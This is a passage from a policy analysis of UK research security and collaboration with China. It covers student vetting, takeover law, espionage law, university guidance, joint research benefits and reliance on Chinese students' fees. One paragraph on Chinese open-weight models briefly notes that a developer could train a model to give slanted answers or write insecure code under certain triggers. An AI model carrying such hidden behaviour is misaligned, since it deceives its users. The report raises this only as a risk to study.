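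Moore understood from officials that the government has too few scientific experts, so complicated applications wait until one is free. Telling the same few people to work faster would probably make vetting less careful. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee broadly accepted the complaint in November 2026. It found that the research security system "lacks agility and speed" and that cautious universities were passing up potentially valuable collaborations as a result, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). The committee asked ministers to give the system more resources.

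Even when the Foreign Office decides quickly and accurately, it can only use what it knows when the student applies, such as where she studied, who is paying for her and what she plans to work on. It cannot know which job she will take five years later.

### Takeovers, licences and the Manchester case

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) lets ministers review, attach conditions to or block acquisitions of companies and assets, including intellectual property. A buyer who takes more than a quarter of the shares or votes in a company in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI and advanced robotics, must notify the government and wait for approval. Parliament first defined the AI category to cover companies whose technology identifies or tracks people, objects or events, or is used for robotics or cyber security. A start-up whose software summarised contracts could therefore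 fall outside it.

Selling or licensing a patent, a design or a piece of software does not trigger the duty to notify the government. The parties may notify it voluntarily, and ministers can call in a deal they hear about for up to five years after it takes place. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether a notified deal needs a full assessment. That assessment can take another 75 working days, or longer if the parties agree, not counting time officials spend waiting for information.

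The government says it received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals and made 17 final orders in the year to March 2025. Almost all of the orders let the deal go ahead with conditions. The figures cover buyers from every country, including Britain, and most of the deals did not involve universities.

A university licence was nevertheless the first deal that ministers blocked under the Act. On 20 July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensor technology to the Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. An ordinary camera records an image and sends it to a separate processor for analysis. In a SCAMP sensor each pixel has its own small processor, so the chip can pick out an edge or a moving object before any image leaves it. This saves time and power, which are scarce on a small robot or drone.

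The licence would have let the company develop, manufacture and sell products based on the sensors. Kwarteng said in his order that the technology was dual use and might help to build defence or technological capabilities that could threaten British security. The short order did not set out evidence that the company planned any military use. Another university's licensing office could learn from it that ministers worried about this kind of sensor, but not whether their concern was the buyer, the design or both.

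The decision was easier to defend than most by the test of marginal contribution, because a chip design is hard to copy without help and few groups in the world work on sensors of this type. The block withheld the right to manufacture and any help from the inventors that came with it, but the Manchester group had already described its sensors in published papers. How much time Chinese engineers lost depends on how hard it is to build the chip from those papers, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

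### Espionage and foreign influence

Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to give material help to a foreign intelligence service with activities that take place in Britain or damage its interests. A person can commit the offence unintentionally if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct could have this effect. Wonkhe argued that MI5's public alert about CGTRI had changed the legal position of the institute's British collaborators, because anyone working on research the institute supports can now be expected to know about the connection.

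That is persuasive when a scientist knows that the institute is paying. It is less clear when her Chinese co-author never mentioned where his grant came from, because the Act's test is what a person ought to have realised given what else they knew. A court would have to decide how much checking the law requires of her. Prosecutors would also need to link the research to activities in Britain or against its interests, and a general gain in the institute's technical skill might not be enough.

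The same Act created the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS), which opened on 1 July 2025. It requires people to disclose what they do for foreign states, but the Home Office does not approve or refuse anything they register. Under the basic tier, anyone whom a foreign state directs to influence British politics must register within 28 days. Under the enhanced tier, for states that ministers consider the highest risk, people must register almost any activity that the state directs in Britain before they begin it.

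When the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme opened, ministers put Russia and Iran on its enhanced tier, but not China. While China stays on the basic tier, a scientist who does robotics research in Britain on the instructions of a Chinese ministry doesn't have to register unless the work also involves political influence. Moving China to the enhanced tier would require such work to be registered. It would also create paperwork for people with harmless links to Chinese state bodies, and a front organisation that already hides its purpose would be unlikely to register. The Russell Group asked the government to give the scheme time to settle before adding to the rules.

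Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency suggested a smaller step to the Business and Trade Committee. He wanted university staff to declare membership of the Chinese Communist Party on the registers where they already list outside interests, and was not sure that FIRS was the right tool. He gave a rough estimate that at least 1,000 or so party members probably work for British universities, and said that membership involves an oath, secrecy and a requirement to inform on people. He stressed that he was not asking universities to dismiss anyone.

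### Advice to universities

In February 2026 Baroness Smith of Malvern, answering for the Department for Education, told the House of Lords that the government expected universities, as independent bodies, to be alert to security risks and obey the law (republished by Parallel Parliament in *Higher Education and Research*, 2026).

MI5's protective security arm launched the main official guidance, Trusted Research, in 2019. It helps academics find out who a partner is, who is behind it and how it could use the results. Moore told MPs that most universities now have a risk group for China or for all international work. Staff investigate a proposed partner, sometimes by searching the Chinese internet for military links, and pass difficult cases to senior managers, who weigh the scientific benefit against the risk.

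Ignoring Trusted Research is not illegal, but a university that does so may find it harder to keep its grants. Since 2021 UKRI, the main public funder, has required universities to do due diligence on the collaborations it funds. In April 2024 it added two conditions on trusted research and stated that recipients must comply with export controls, the NSI Act and ATAS, according to UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation*. These terms do not apply to collaborations without UKRI funding.

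A university that is unsure about a partner can ask the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), a government unit set up in 2021. In March 2026 it had 19 staff, 13 of them advisers. RCAT (2026) reported that in its first four years of advising it worked with more than 155 institutions and handled over 500 cases. AI and advanced robotics were among the subjects it advised on most, and export controls were the most common issue.

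Five hundred cases in four years is about ten a month for the whole country. Moore described the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) as "a bit stretched". Its surveys found that universities were more confident about research security in 2025 than in 2023, although these were self-assessments. RCAT asks academics to go through their institution's nominated contact. This saves its 13 advisers from answering thousands of individual scientists, but it means RCAT mostly hears about projects a university already knows about.

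Moore told MPs that officials advise case by case and do not put whole technologies, such as AI, off limits. Justin Madders, a Labour member of the committee, recalled that the computer scientist Wendy Hall had found the British rules on using open Chinese AI models quite restrictive. Moore did not know who had advised her, but guessed it was someone in the security services or a government department. Unlike a blanket rule, individual advice can take account of a project's details, but it leaves a scientist with an ordinary question no published rule to look up.

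### One laboratory, three links to China

An invented example shows how the checks fit together. A robotics laboratory at an English university is writing software that lets ten small robots search a collapsed tunnel, share a map and keep working when the radio fails. The laboratory wants to take on a doctoral student from China. One of its lecturers has been working informally with a friend at a Chinese university that does defence research. A company in Shenzhen wants to license the software and a sensor the laboratory designed.

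The student has to apply for an ATAS certificate. The Foreign Office may refuse her if, for example, she has trained at a military institute, or it may take so long to approve her that the laboratory's sponsor is no longer willing to wait. Once she arrives, she can learn almost everything the group knows. Export controls apply again if she sends controlled files home or opens them while visiting her parents there. If she later joins a Chinese drone company, she takes her skills with her, and no British official has to approve the move.

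The company's request will probably get the closest look. The university can check who owns the firm, ask RCAT for advice and notify the deal under the NSI Act. It will also need an export licence if the lists cover the software or the sensor, or if officials say that the Chinese military may use them. Ministers could block the deal, as they did at Manchester. If the company had offered to buy 30% of a spin-out from the laboratory, it would have had to notify the government. It doesn't need anyone's permission to wait for the laboratory to publish and then write its own version.

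The lecturer and his friend have no contract, and no money changes hands. The university may not know that they work together, in which case RCAT will not hear of it either. Export law still covers the drafts and code that the lecturer emails, but he has to realise this and ask first. FIRS does not apply because nobody is directing him to influence politics, and section 3 applies only if his work could help an intelligence service. A training session in his department may be the only check that reaches him in time. Dunning asked the committee how anyone could regulate a researcher who wants to write a paper with a friend in China, and none of the witnesses had a legal answer.

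Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* reports that the Alan Turing Institute urged standard risk reviews before publication. Such a review would give the university another chance to notice who employs the friend, but by then the two men might have been exchanging ideas for a year. The review could still keep a sensitive detail out of the paper, but the friend might already know it.

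The student, the licence and the friendship may also look more worrying together than they do separately. Suppose the friend's university partly owns the Shenzhen company and also helped pay for the student's earlier research. The Foreign Office checks the student and the trade department checks the licence, but nobody checks the friendship, and no law requires anyone to consider all three together. The university's research office is best placed to do so, provided the lecturer has told it about his friend.

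### Examples, explanations and records

The Russell Group wants the government to provide declassified cases that universities can show to sceptical professors. It also wants officials to explain their reasons when they block an activity, so that the university can avoid repeating the mistake. It complains that government departments give universities inconsistent messages about China.

Topley points to a February 2025 Coventry University report that documents incidents at British universities. In one, an overseas partner pressed a university to share controlled research data, and the university urgently reviewed its obligations under export law. Academic case studies like this weaken the claim that universities have nothing to show their staff, but they leave out what the security services know, which is what a doubtful professor is most likely to ask about.

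In 2024 Moore called for security clearances for key university staff, so that officials could share classified information with them, and welcomed the government's plans to consult on the idea. A cleared manager could make better decisions about a particular partner but still could not tell a professor why a project had to stop, so clearances would not replace public examples.

Britain also has no national record of research collaborations. A 2023 law would let the Office for Students, the regulator for English universities, monitor overseas funding for threats to free speech and academic freedom. After the MI5 alert, Wonkhe noted that this power was not in force and would not have dealt with espionage, but that the information would have been useful. A record of declared funding would have helped universities search for the institute's name, but it would have missed grants that went to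 a Chinese partner and never reached Britain.

Any new register would add to rules that universities already find burdensome. The Russell Group wants the government to measure the combined costs and benefits of the existing rules first, and says their complexity deters some collaboration regardless of the risk. In *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*, Salmon (2026) says the science minister was unexpectedly candid about bureaucracy in a speech to university leaders in September 2026.

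### Who should pay?

When the government blocks a Chinese investment, the research sometimes goes no further. Moore told MPs that some universities had seen such work go undeveloped because no British investor stepped in. He called this "a job half done" and said the government should be required to consider funding research it judges too risky to let go abroad. In written evidence, the Russell Group asks for a formal, accelerated route to such funding.

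There is a reasonable case for this, because a sensor valuable enough to keep from China might benefit somebody in Britain, and McDonald has said he wants the country to retain the benefits of its own research. But a technology can be dangerous to export without being a good investment, and the lack of British buyers may mean it is not one. An automatic payment would also give universities a reason to look for Chinese bidders whom ministers were likely to reject. Moore proposed only a duty to consider funding, which avoids most of that problem. Neither he nor the Russell Group said how many projects had stalled, so the cost is hard to estimate.

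The Russell Group also wants a fund for research security, modelled on one Canada launched in 2022. The Canadian scheme provides Ca$125 million (about £74 million) over five years and gives more to universities that do more research. Moore wrote in Research Professional News that Canadian universities had used the money to secure laboratories, strengthen cyber defences and hire their own security staff, including analysts who use public sources to investigate partners. He told MPs in 2026 that Canadian teams that began with one person now included Mandarin speakers who could trace who owned a partner's subsidiaries.

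Such staff could find some of the connections in the invented robotics case. Universities say they can't easily pay for these staff, since 45% of those in England were forecasting a deficit for 2025–26. The Russell Group estimated that a British fund would cost about £25 million a year, and Moore told MPs it would cost roughly £100 million over three or four years. The annual £25 million is little more than a thousandth of the £20 billion that the government was planning to spend each year on research. Shared equally among the 155 institutions that RCAT has advised, it would give each about £160,000, enough for two or three analysts.

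Christopher Smith of UKRI was not convinced that Britain should copy the scheme. He told the committee that the two countries differ in the number and scale of their universities, and that security is "an absolute obligation" which universities should fund from their own budgets. He said knowledge of Mandarin was already improving and could spread over time. He preferred to discuss how Britain could get the same results in its own way. He also warned that more regulation could further delay decisions that were already slow.

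Smith is right that a university should not need a special grant to obey the law, but much of this work goes beyond what the law requires. Tracing a Chinese partner's owners also helps other universities that deal with the same partner, so each has a reason to spend less on it than would be best for them all. This is an argument for public money, though not necessarily for 155 separate teams. A shared group of Mandarin-speaking investigators, perhaps inside RCAT, might do more for £25 million a year than two or three analysts in every university. The Russell Group, whose members would gain most from a fund allocated by research intensity, as Canada's is, has also asked for more investment in RCAT.

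### The promised strategy

The government has promised a research security strategy that might settle some of these arguments, but had not published one by late September 2026. The work began under the Conservatives, who lost office in July 2024. Parallel Parliament (2024) records a minister telling the Lords in April 2024 that the science department was reviewing whether existing protections worked, and that the government would consult on its response that summer. Ministers also said they would look at extra resources for university security.

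Labour took up the idea. Kanishka Narayan, then a science minister, said in November 2025 that the strategy would "for the first time present a single, coordinated Government view" of research security and explain how a strong security culture supports growth. He gave no publication date, saying only that it would appear when complete, according to Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). Andy Burnham then abolished the department that was writing the strategy, and ten months after Narayan's statement, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) still described it as "upcoming".

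A single government view would resolve the Russell Group's complaint about mixed messages if departments kept to it, but it would not by itself produce more scientific experts or shorten the wait for a certificate. A 2025 RUSI commentary argued that the strategy must describe prominent failures, preferably with names, rather than make general statements about threats. It also called for the strategy to make clear to university leaders that they could not leave research security to mid-level compliance staff.

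## What does the UK gain from joint research with China?

Joint research gives British scientists access to people, equipment and patients that Britain is short of, and a closer view of fields where China is ahead. In at least one case it has also changed Chinese policy. These gains are hard to measure. Citations of joint papers, which supporters of collaboration often use as evidence, probably make the benefit look larger than it is.

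### How much joint research is there?

The share of British research papers with a co-author in China rose from around 1% in 2000 to around 10% in 2021, according to King's College London's *The China question revisited* (2023). The Conversation puts the share for 2019 at about 11%, which placed China second to the United States (19%) and slightly ahead of Germany (10.5%). China remained second in the Russell Group's count of papers from 2020 to 2025.

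The ties are closer in AI. In June 2025 the British Council, which promotes British culture and education abroad, and Universities UK International, the universities' body for overseas work, published a report on Chinese research. According to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China* (2025), the report found that 24% of the UK's AI research collaborations were with China, up from 18% in 2018. But Coe, in *UUKi and the British Council consolidate what we know*, quotes a passage from the report that gives 24% as China's share of the UK's total AI output, up from 16%.

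The two versions differ considerably. If 60% of British AI papers have a foreign co-author, the same share as for British papers in general, then 24% of the collaborations would be about 14% of all the papers, while 24% of all the papers would be 40% of the collaborations. Coe quotes the report directly, so the higher figure may be right. In either version, China's share grew by at least a third in six years.

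If British and Chinese researchers stopped working together, the British would lose a larger part of their network. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research data company Digital Science. Hook found that China was the top AI research partner of the UK, the US and the EU, but relied less on these collaborations than they did. In 2024 China published as many AI papers as the other three combined.

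China's part in British research grew in four of the five technologies the British government counts as critical (AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications and semiconductors) but not in the fifth, quantum technologies, Times Higher Education reported. Between 2019 and 2024 British and Chinese authors wrote 45,510 joint publications in engineering and 30,590 in computer science. An earlier King's College London report, *The China question*, found 20 subjects in which work with China made up more than a fifth of Britain's high-impact research. The share was above 30% in telecommunications, ceramics, and automation and control systems. Automation and control covers much of the mathematics used to steer drones, so some of Britain's most productive links with China are in subjects with obvious military uses.

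### Do citations measure the benefit?

The British Council report also compared how often other scientists cite British AI papers. It used field-weighted citation impact, which divides a paper's citations by the world average for papers of the same subject, year and type, so a score of 1.0 is average. Coe reports scores of 2.1 for papers with Chinese co-authors and 1.64 for papers by British authors alone, a difference of 28%.

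Foreign partners of every nationality go with higher scores, however. The UK government's *International comparison of the UK research base, 2025* (2025) gives these averages for British papers in all subjects:

| Authors of the paper | Citation impact, 2018–22 |
|---|---|
| One author | 0.89 |
| Several authors at one institution | 1.17 |
| Authors at two or more UK institutions | 1.35 |
| Authors in two or more countries | 1.88 |

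International papers scored 39% higher than papers by authors at several British institutions, and the gap with all domestic papers would be wider. The comparison is rough because AI may differ from other subjects, but it does not suggest that a Chinese partner adds more citations than a foreign partner usually does.

Some of the extra citations come from wider exposure rather than higher quality. A paper by authors in Leeds and Shanghai reaches colleagues in both places, and China, which produced a quarter of the world's papers in 2022, has many researchers who might cite it.

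Stronger researchers also attract more foreign partners. If a leading Edinburgh group writes a paper with a leading Beijing group, other scientists would probably have cited the Edinburgh group heavily anyway, so comparing the joint paper with the average British paper overstates the Chinese partner's contribution. Fashionable topics can have a similar effect, because the measure adjusts for the field but not for every topic within it. If foreign partners gather around language models in a year when papers on that topic are widely cited, joint papers will score higher partly because of their subject.

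Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Which international co-authorships produce higher quality journal articles?*, avoided some of these problems by using expert judgements. They analysed 148,977 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research. At least two senior academics had read each article and graded it from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. The researchers then separated the effect of having foreign authors from the effect of having more authors, since papers by larger teams tend to score better wherever the authors live.

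International partners raised the odds of a higher grade in 27 of the 34 subject areas, so collaboration abroad seems to go with better work as well as more citations. Papers with Chinese co-authors also scored above papers by British authors alone, but little or none of the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other factors. The articles date from 2014 to 2020, and Chinese science has improved since then. Universities had also chosen their best work to submit, which may hide differences among ordinary papers. Still, this is better evidence than the citation scores, and it gives little support to the idea that a Chinese co-author generally improves a British paper.

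### Patients, batteries and an antibiotic

An average over thousands of papers can hide large gains in particular projects. Some of these gains come from access to China's researchers, infrastructure and market. China has 1.87 million researchers, about a quarter of the world's research and development workforce, according to the UK government. Nature Research Intelligence's *The innovation and collaboration landscape* (2025), which UKRI commissioned, says that partners can also use well-developed Chinese infrastructure and test new technologies in a very large market. For example, British and Chinese researchers and companies already work together at a carbon capture centre in Guangzhou.

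The case for access is clearest in medicine. A cancer that affects one person in 100,000 each year produces about 700 new patients in Britain and 14,000 in China. A trial that needs 2,000 patients could take many years in Britain alone. The Russell Group told MPs that China's population makes it particularly valuable for large trials of drugs that British patients can then use, and cited a China–UK alliance on preventing and controlling cancer. Having more patients also helps AI researchers, because software that looks for a rare tumour in scans needs many examples to learn from.

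A British group can also learn from a Chinese partner that is ahead in its field. Chinese researchers produced 68% of the highly cited papers on batteries between 2019 and 2023, according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute count quoted by the Russell Group. Co-authors can pick up skills that are hard to learn from papers alone, such as how the Chinese laboratory makes its cells.

In AI, the most useful thing for the UK to learn from China may be how to do research with less computing power. Hook told Ellis that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown China could innovate around American restrictions on chips. British university groups also have far less computing power than the large American companies, so Chinese methods of using less of it could help them. But Chinese developers already publish many of these methods along with their models, and nobody has measured how much a partnership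 would add to the published work.

Joint research can also influence Chinese policy, though this is the rarest gain. Chinese farmers used to make their animals grow faster by feeding them colistin, an antibiotic that doctors keep for infections other drugs cannot cure. This gave bacteria more chances to become resistant to it. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *UK-China R&D Collaboration*, research funded by UKRI led China to ban this use nationwide. That account comes from UKRI's side, and Chinese officials presumably had other evidence and reasons too. But British patients also benefit from the ban, because resistant bacteria cross borders.

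That case concerned farming rules rather than how scientists behave. Joint work gives British researchers a chance to influence research norms too, for example by persuading Chinese colleagues to document where their data came from or to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it. But AI has no example as clear as colistin, and a country that publishes as much AI research as China has less need to adopt a British partner's rules.

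### The Joint Commission's four fields

The government makes its own choices about where to collaborate mainly through the Joint Commission, the UK–China ministerial meeting on science and technology that sets priorities for officially supported joint research. Lord Vallance, then the British science minister, and Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister for science and technology, co-chaired the session in Beijing on 11 November 2025.

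According to the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025), UK and Chinese ministers agreed that joint research should focus on climate change and the environment, planetary sciences and astronomy, health, and agriculture and food. AI is not on the list. Even in these four fields, some sub-sectors, which the statement does not name, will be out of scope for government support because of national security and each country's laws. The ministers also agreed that research should be secure and reciprocal, with partners sharing the results, and that each side must follow the other's rules on data and intellectual property.

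Vallance's department explained the choice of the four fields in *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China*, saying that Britain stood to benefit from them while other areas posed more risk. Climate and disease also affect both countries regardless of their disputes, and neither government gains much by withholding a better forecast from the other.

Very little new money seems to have followed. At the meeting the two ministers "explored the possibility" of a joint call for climate research, known as a Flagship Challenge, but did not promise to fund it. Officials had agreed to work on sustainable cities and on how climate affects health. Seven months later, Christopher Smith of UKRI told the Business and Trade Committee that investing in the agreed fields would be the most useful step, and warned against identifying areas for confident collaboration and then not funding them.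 Ben Moore of the Russell Group also asked for funding for the Flagship Challenge. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished the department that would have run the call.

UKRI has had an office in China since 2007, which negotiates joint funding programmes with Chinese agencies, according to UKRI's *Our international offices*. Earlier joint funding calls paid for research on healthy ageing, epidemic preparedness and antibiotic resistance, and scientists presented the results at a workshop before the Joint Commission met.

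In October 2026, Chinese scientists publicly criticised UKRI for withdrawing funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese scientists criticise 'troubling' UKRI funding withdrawal* (2026), which called the rebuke unusual. Britain had given up a leadership role earlier that year, and there were questions about whether China might take it over. A partner that cuts its funding can lose influence even when the decision is unrelated to security.

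### What does leaving out AI mean in practice?

Researchers in all four fields use AI, and the Joint Commission's statement does not exclude it as a tool. Astronomers use it to sort images of the sky, and doctors use it to read scans. An official programme could therefore support a good deal of machine learning without being labelled as AI research.

Joint projects in agreed fields still need the ordinary checks, because the software they produce could be put to harmful uses. For example, a project to find out which streets in a Chinese city become dangerous in a heatwave would fit well with the agreed work on cities and health. But if the team trained software to count people in camera footage and record where they go, the police could use the same software to follow them.

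Joint AI research outside the four fields remains legal. When it announced the meeting, the government said it encourages British institutions to pursue partnerships abroad if they follow the security rules. Smith gave MPs a stricter account in June, saying the Joint Commission had set out preferred areas and "areas where we will not collaborate." The published statement bans no field, but a computer scientist who heard only Smith's account might think she could not work with China on AI.

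Leaving AI out of official funding also has a drawback for security, because applicants for that funding face peer review and questions about their partner, while colleagues who write a paper together without a grant do not. The government has good reasons not to fund joint work on drone swarms, but by excluding the whole field of AI it also gives up the chance to steer researchers toward safer subjects, such as checking whether medical software works equally well on British and Chinese patients.

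### Using Chinese open-weight models

British researchers can benefit from Chinese AI without a Chinese partner. A scientist who runs an open-weight model on her university's computers can examine its parameters, retrain it on specialist data or remove parts of it to see what changes. The company that owns a closed model only lets her send questions and read the answers. Chinese laboratories make the best open-weight models, so a rule against using them would affect some kinds of AI research more than a ban on joint papers would.

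Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton appears to have met such restrictions. Justin Madders relayed her complaint to the Business and Trade Committee, recalling evidence she gave to a separate inquiry on AI. He thought she was talking about academic work, but said he did not want to put words in her mouth.

That is weak evidence of a general problem, but the complaint is plausible. An official who worries about Chinese technology may not distinguish between a chatbot that sends every question to a company in China and a copy of the same model running on a computer in Southampton. The company can keep whatever the researcher types into the chatbot, but the downloaded copy sends nothing back unless the software around it opens a connection, which a university can block.

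The developer of a downloaded model may still have trained it to give slanted answers on political subjects or to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule this out. That is a good reason not to let it run a hospital's network, but a weaker reason to stop a researcher from studying it on an isolated machine, particularly if she is looking for these faults. Downloading a model also transfers know-how from China to Britain, so the usual fear of technology transfer does not apply. If the restrictions are as Hall reportedly described them, a short published rule that separates studying a model from relying on it would remove much of their harm to research.

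### What does restriction cost?

A University of Manchester team published the most direct British evidence in September 2026. Times Higher Education reported that the team found tighter research security can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, and that academics criticised the measures. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activity because they fear trouble or find the paperwork too burdensome.

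The University of Manchester's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes a UKRI-funded study led by Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li. The team planned to use publication records to identify academics who work with foreign colleagues, survey many of them and interview some in depth. This is a sensible way to find out whether academics feel discouraged and what they say they have given up, but it is less suited to showing how much good research Britain has lost. Academics who dislike the rules have a reason to stress the harm, and some of the projects they dropped may have been ones the rules were meant to stop.

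Publication figures don't yet show a general decline in joint research with China. Britain introduced or strengthened most of its research security laws between 2019 and 2024, and China's share of British AI research rose throughout that period. The share might have grown faster without the laws. Papers also appear a year or more after the work begins, so if scientists turned down Chinese partners in 2024, that year's figures would barely change.

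RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* argued in March 2026 that universities bear a disproportionate share of the burden of protecting national security, while working from ambiguous guidance. A university that is unsure about a project has good reason to refuse it, since refusing means losing only that project, while accepting could lead to bad press if the project turns out to be harmful.

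The United States is a harsher case of restriction. In November 2018 the Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft that led to investigations of academics with Chinese links. The department ended it in February 2022 (*Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, 2023).

*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) compared the papers that Chinese scientists wrote with Americans to those they wrote with colleagues in 28 European countries, including Britain, between 2016 and 2021. China's collaboration with the rest of the world fell sharply in 2021, and most of all with the United States. The American decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, which suggests a political cause. This is more convincing because collaboration with Europe fell less, though Covid closed laboratories and borders there too. The comparison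 can't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of visa restrictions, the trade war or decisions in Beijing, and the study suggests that both governments contributed.

Joint papers can decline without science getting worse, because Americans who stopped writing with Chinese colleagues may have found other partners or subjects. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines scientists who changed subjects in this way. Changing subjects lets researchers keep publishing, but they may have to abandon years of specialist experience.

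*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found that most scientists of Chinese origin in the United States felt the chilling effect of possible investigation and prosecution. Some considered leaving the country, especially junior academics and those with federal grants. Others, most commonly in engineering and computer science, considered not applying for federal grants. This works against the purpose of the policy, because scientists without federal grants no longer have to tell the government about their foreign ties as a condition of funding.

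The National Institutes of Health, America's main funder of medical research, ran its own campaign over undisclosed foreign links. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* in 2023 that the campaign had upended hundreds of lives and ended scores of academic careers.

British policy has been milder, and British scientists have not faced a comparable series of prosecutions, so the American evidence is a poor guide to the harm done by slow visa checks. But it has become more relevant since MI5's alert about CGTRI raised the prospect of prosecutions. If the police begin to investigate people who didn't know where a colleague's money came from, British scientists of Chinese origin may react much as their American counterparts did.

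### Could Britain work with someone else?

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked Smith in June what would happen if Parliament banned all work with Chinese scientists. Smith said a rule against ever speaking to people from one part of the world would bring "only loss" and be extremely hard to enforce. But he said British science could survive choosing its subjects carefully, and that it had other partners in Europe and the United States.

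The overall figures support him. About 60% of British papers have a foreign co-author and about 10% have a Chinese one, so roughly five in six international papers involve nobody in China. British scientists would also be attractive partners elsewhere, since more than a quarter of British AI papers rank among the world's most cited 10%, according to Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026). If papers with foreign co-authors tend to be better wherever the co-author is based, a British group might do just as well with a partner in Zurich, Toronto or Tokyo, who would usually bring fewer security problems.

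A study of almost 90,000 papers from 2010 to 2022 found that more British scholars looked to China for funding as relations with Europe became uncertain after the Brexit referendum, according to Times Higher Education's *Brexit led UK scholars to seek funding from China, study finds* (2025). If they did so partly because European money had become less certain, reliable European funding could draw some of them back. The study also found that British research received less recognition than before Brexit, so changing partners may have had a downside.

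The United States may also attach conditions. In July 2026 its National Science Foundation, a major public funder, proposed to bar the people it funds from nearly all collaboration with China, according to Laurenceson and Sun (2026). A British group that joined an American project to replace a Chinese one might then find it harder to keep its remaining Chinese partners. Laurenceson and Sun were writing about Australia, which would find it much harder than Britain to replace Chinese projects with American ones. Since 2020, 52% of Australia's most highly cited papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics have had Chinese co-authors, three times the share with American co-authors.

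Alternatives to Chinese partners are also becoming relatively scarcer. According to the UK government's comparison, Chinese authors contributed to 46% of the world's most cited 1% of papers in 2022, compared with 27% for Americans. China's share had risen by almost two-thirds in four years, while Japan's had barely changed. The British Council warned that if rivalry pushed British scientists away from China in many subjects at once, the quality of their research might suffer. The council exists partly to promote such ties, but it is right that China's share of highly cited research is growing.

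How easily Britain could replace a Chinese partner depends on what the partner provides. A group working on the theory of machine learning can find excellent colleagues in Europe, North America or Japan, and can read what Chinese scientists publish. A battery laboratory would have fewer good alternatives, because Chinese researchers produce most of the leading work. A doctor who needs thousands of patients with a rare cancer might recruit them through hospitals in many European countries, but this would cost more and take longer. British scientists who want to reduce the use of antibiotics on Chinese farms have to work with people in China.

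## What do Chinese students bring, and what risks come with them?

Chinese students' fees pay for research and for teaching British students at British universities, and Chinese students make up a large share of postgraduates in science and engineering. A university that relies on their fees will be short of money if they stop coming. Graduates may leave with scarce skills, and the Chinese state may pressure students or use their fees as leverage over universities. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, shortening post-study work visas probably sends more trained people back to China.

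### Who comes, and where do they study?

About 143,000 students from mainland China were at British universities in 2024–25, 4.5% fewer than a year earlier, according to official statistics quoted in 中国侨网's *《2026—27英国留学与求职报告》发布* (2026). The Russell Group says its 24 universities teach more than 100,000 Chinese students, who make up 73% of those in Britain and 42% of the group's international students.

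University College London (UCL) has the most mainland Chinese students, with 14,175, more than half of its international total. Manchester has 9,445 and Edinburgh 7,225, according to the same statistics. Sir Peter Mathieson, Edinburgh's principal, told the Business and Trade Committee in April 2026 that 9,000 or 10,000 students from China were on his campus at any one time. His figure may be higher partly because it includes students from Hong Kong.

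Of the mainland students, 60,315 were full-time undergraduates, and most of the rest were postgraduates. Times Higher Education reported that 78,265 Chinese students were on taught postgraduate courses in 2021–22, compared with 55,195 undergraduates. Most of these postgraduate courses are one-year master's degrees, so a university has to replace nearly all of those students every autumn.

Britain issued 86,400 student visas to mainland Chinese applicants in the latest annual figures, about 14% fewer than the year before, according to Caixin's *中国超越印度再次成为英国学生签证发放最大对象国* (2026). China still overtook India as the largest source of students because Indian numbers fell further. But by 30 June 2026 the number of mainland applicants for undergraduate courses had risen by 12.2%. Undergraduates normally pay fees for at least three years, so universities would have a steadier income if those applicants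 enrolled.

### Why do universities depend on their fees?

Governments in the UK limit what universities can charge most British undergraduates, but universities set their own fees for students from abroad. Universities also lose money on research, because funders seldom pay its full cost. The Russell Group puts the shortfall at £2 billion for teaching home students and £6.2 billion for research, and says universities use surpluses from international fees to cover it. Fees from Chinese students, whatever they study, may therefore help pay for research in fields such as robotics.

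Universities vary widely in how much they depend on Chinese students' fees. Times Higher Education's *Chinese pay lion’s share of master’s fees at top UK universities* estimated that Chinese students provided 40% of UCL's fee income in 2021–22, up from 14% seven years earlier. The estimate was 38% at Southampton and 37% at Sheffield, but only 11–12% at Oxford and Cambridge. These figures are approximate because they combine enrolments with average fees, and they are shares of fee income rather than total income.

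Mathieson told MPs that a sudden stop in international recruitment would "drive a coach and horses" through the business model of most British universities. At the start of the pandemic, Edinburgh calculated that it could last about four years without international students, even if it made no savings. It has not repeated the calculation, but he thought the figure would now be "much less than four years".

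A hypothetical university shows how the losses build up. It collects £500 million a year in fees, including £200 million from Chinese students, the same share as at UCL. One-year master's students pay £120 million of that, and undergraduates on three-year courses pay the other £80 million. The university normally runs an annual surplus of £20 million. Then the number of new Chinese students halves and stays at that level.

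| | Fees lost | Costs saved | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | – | – | £20 million surplus |
| First year | £73 million | £18 million | £35 million deficit |
| Second year | £87 million | £22 million | £45 million deficit |
| Third year | £100 million | £25 million | £55 million deficit |

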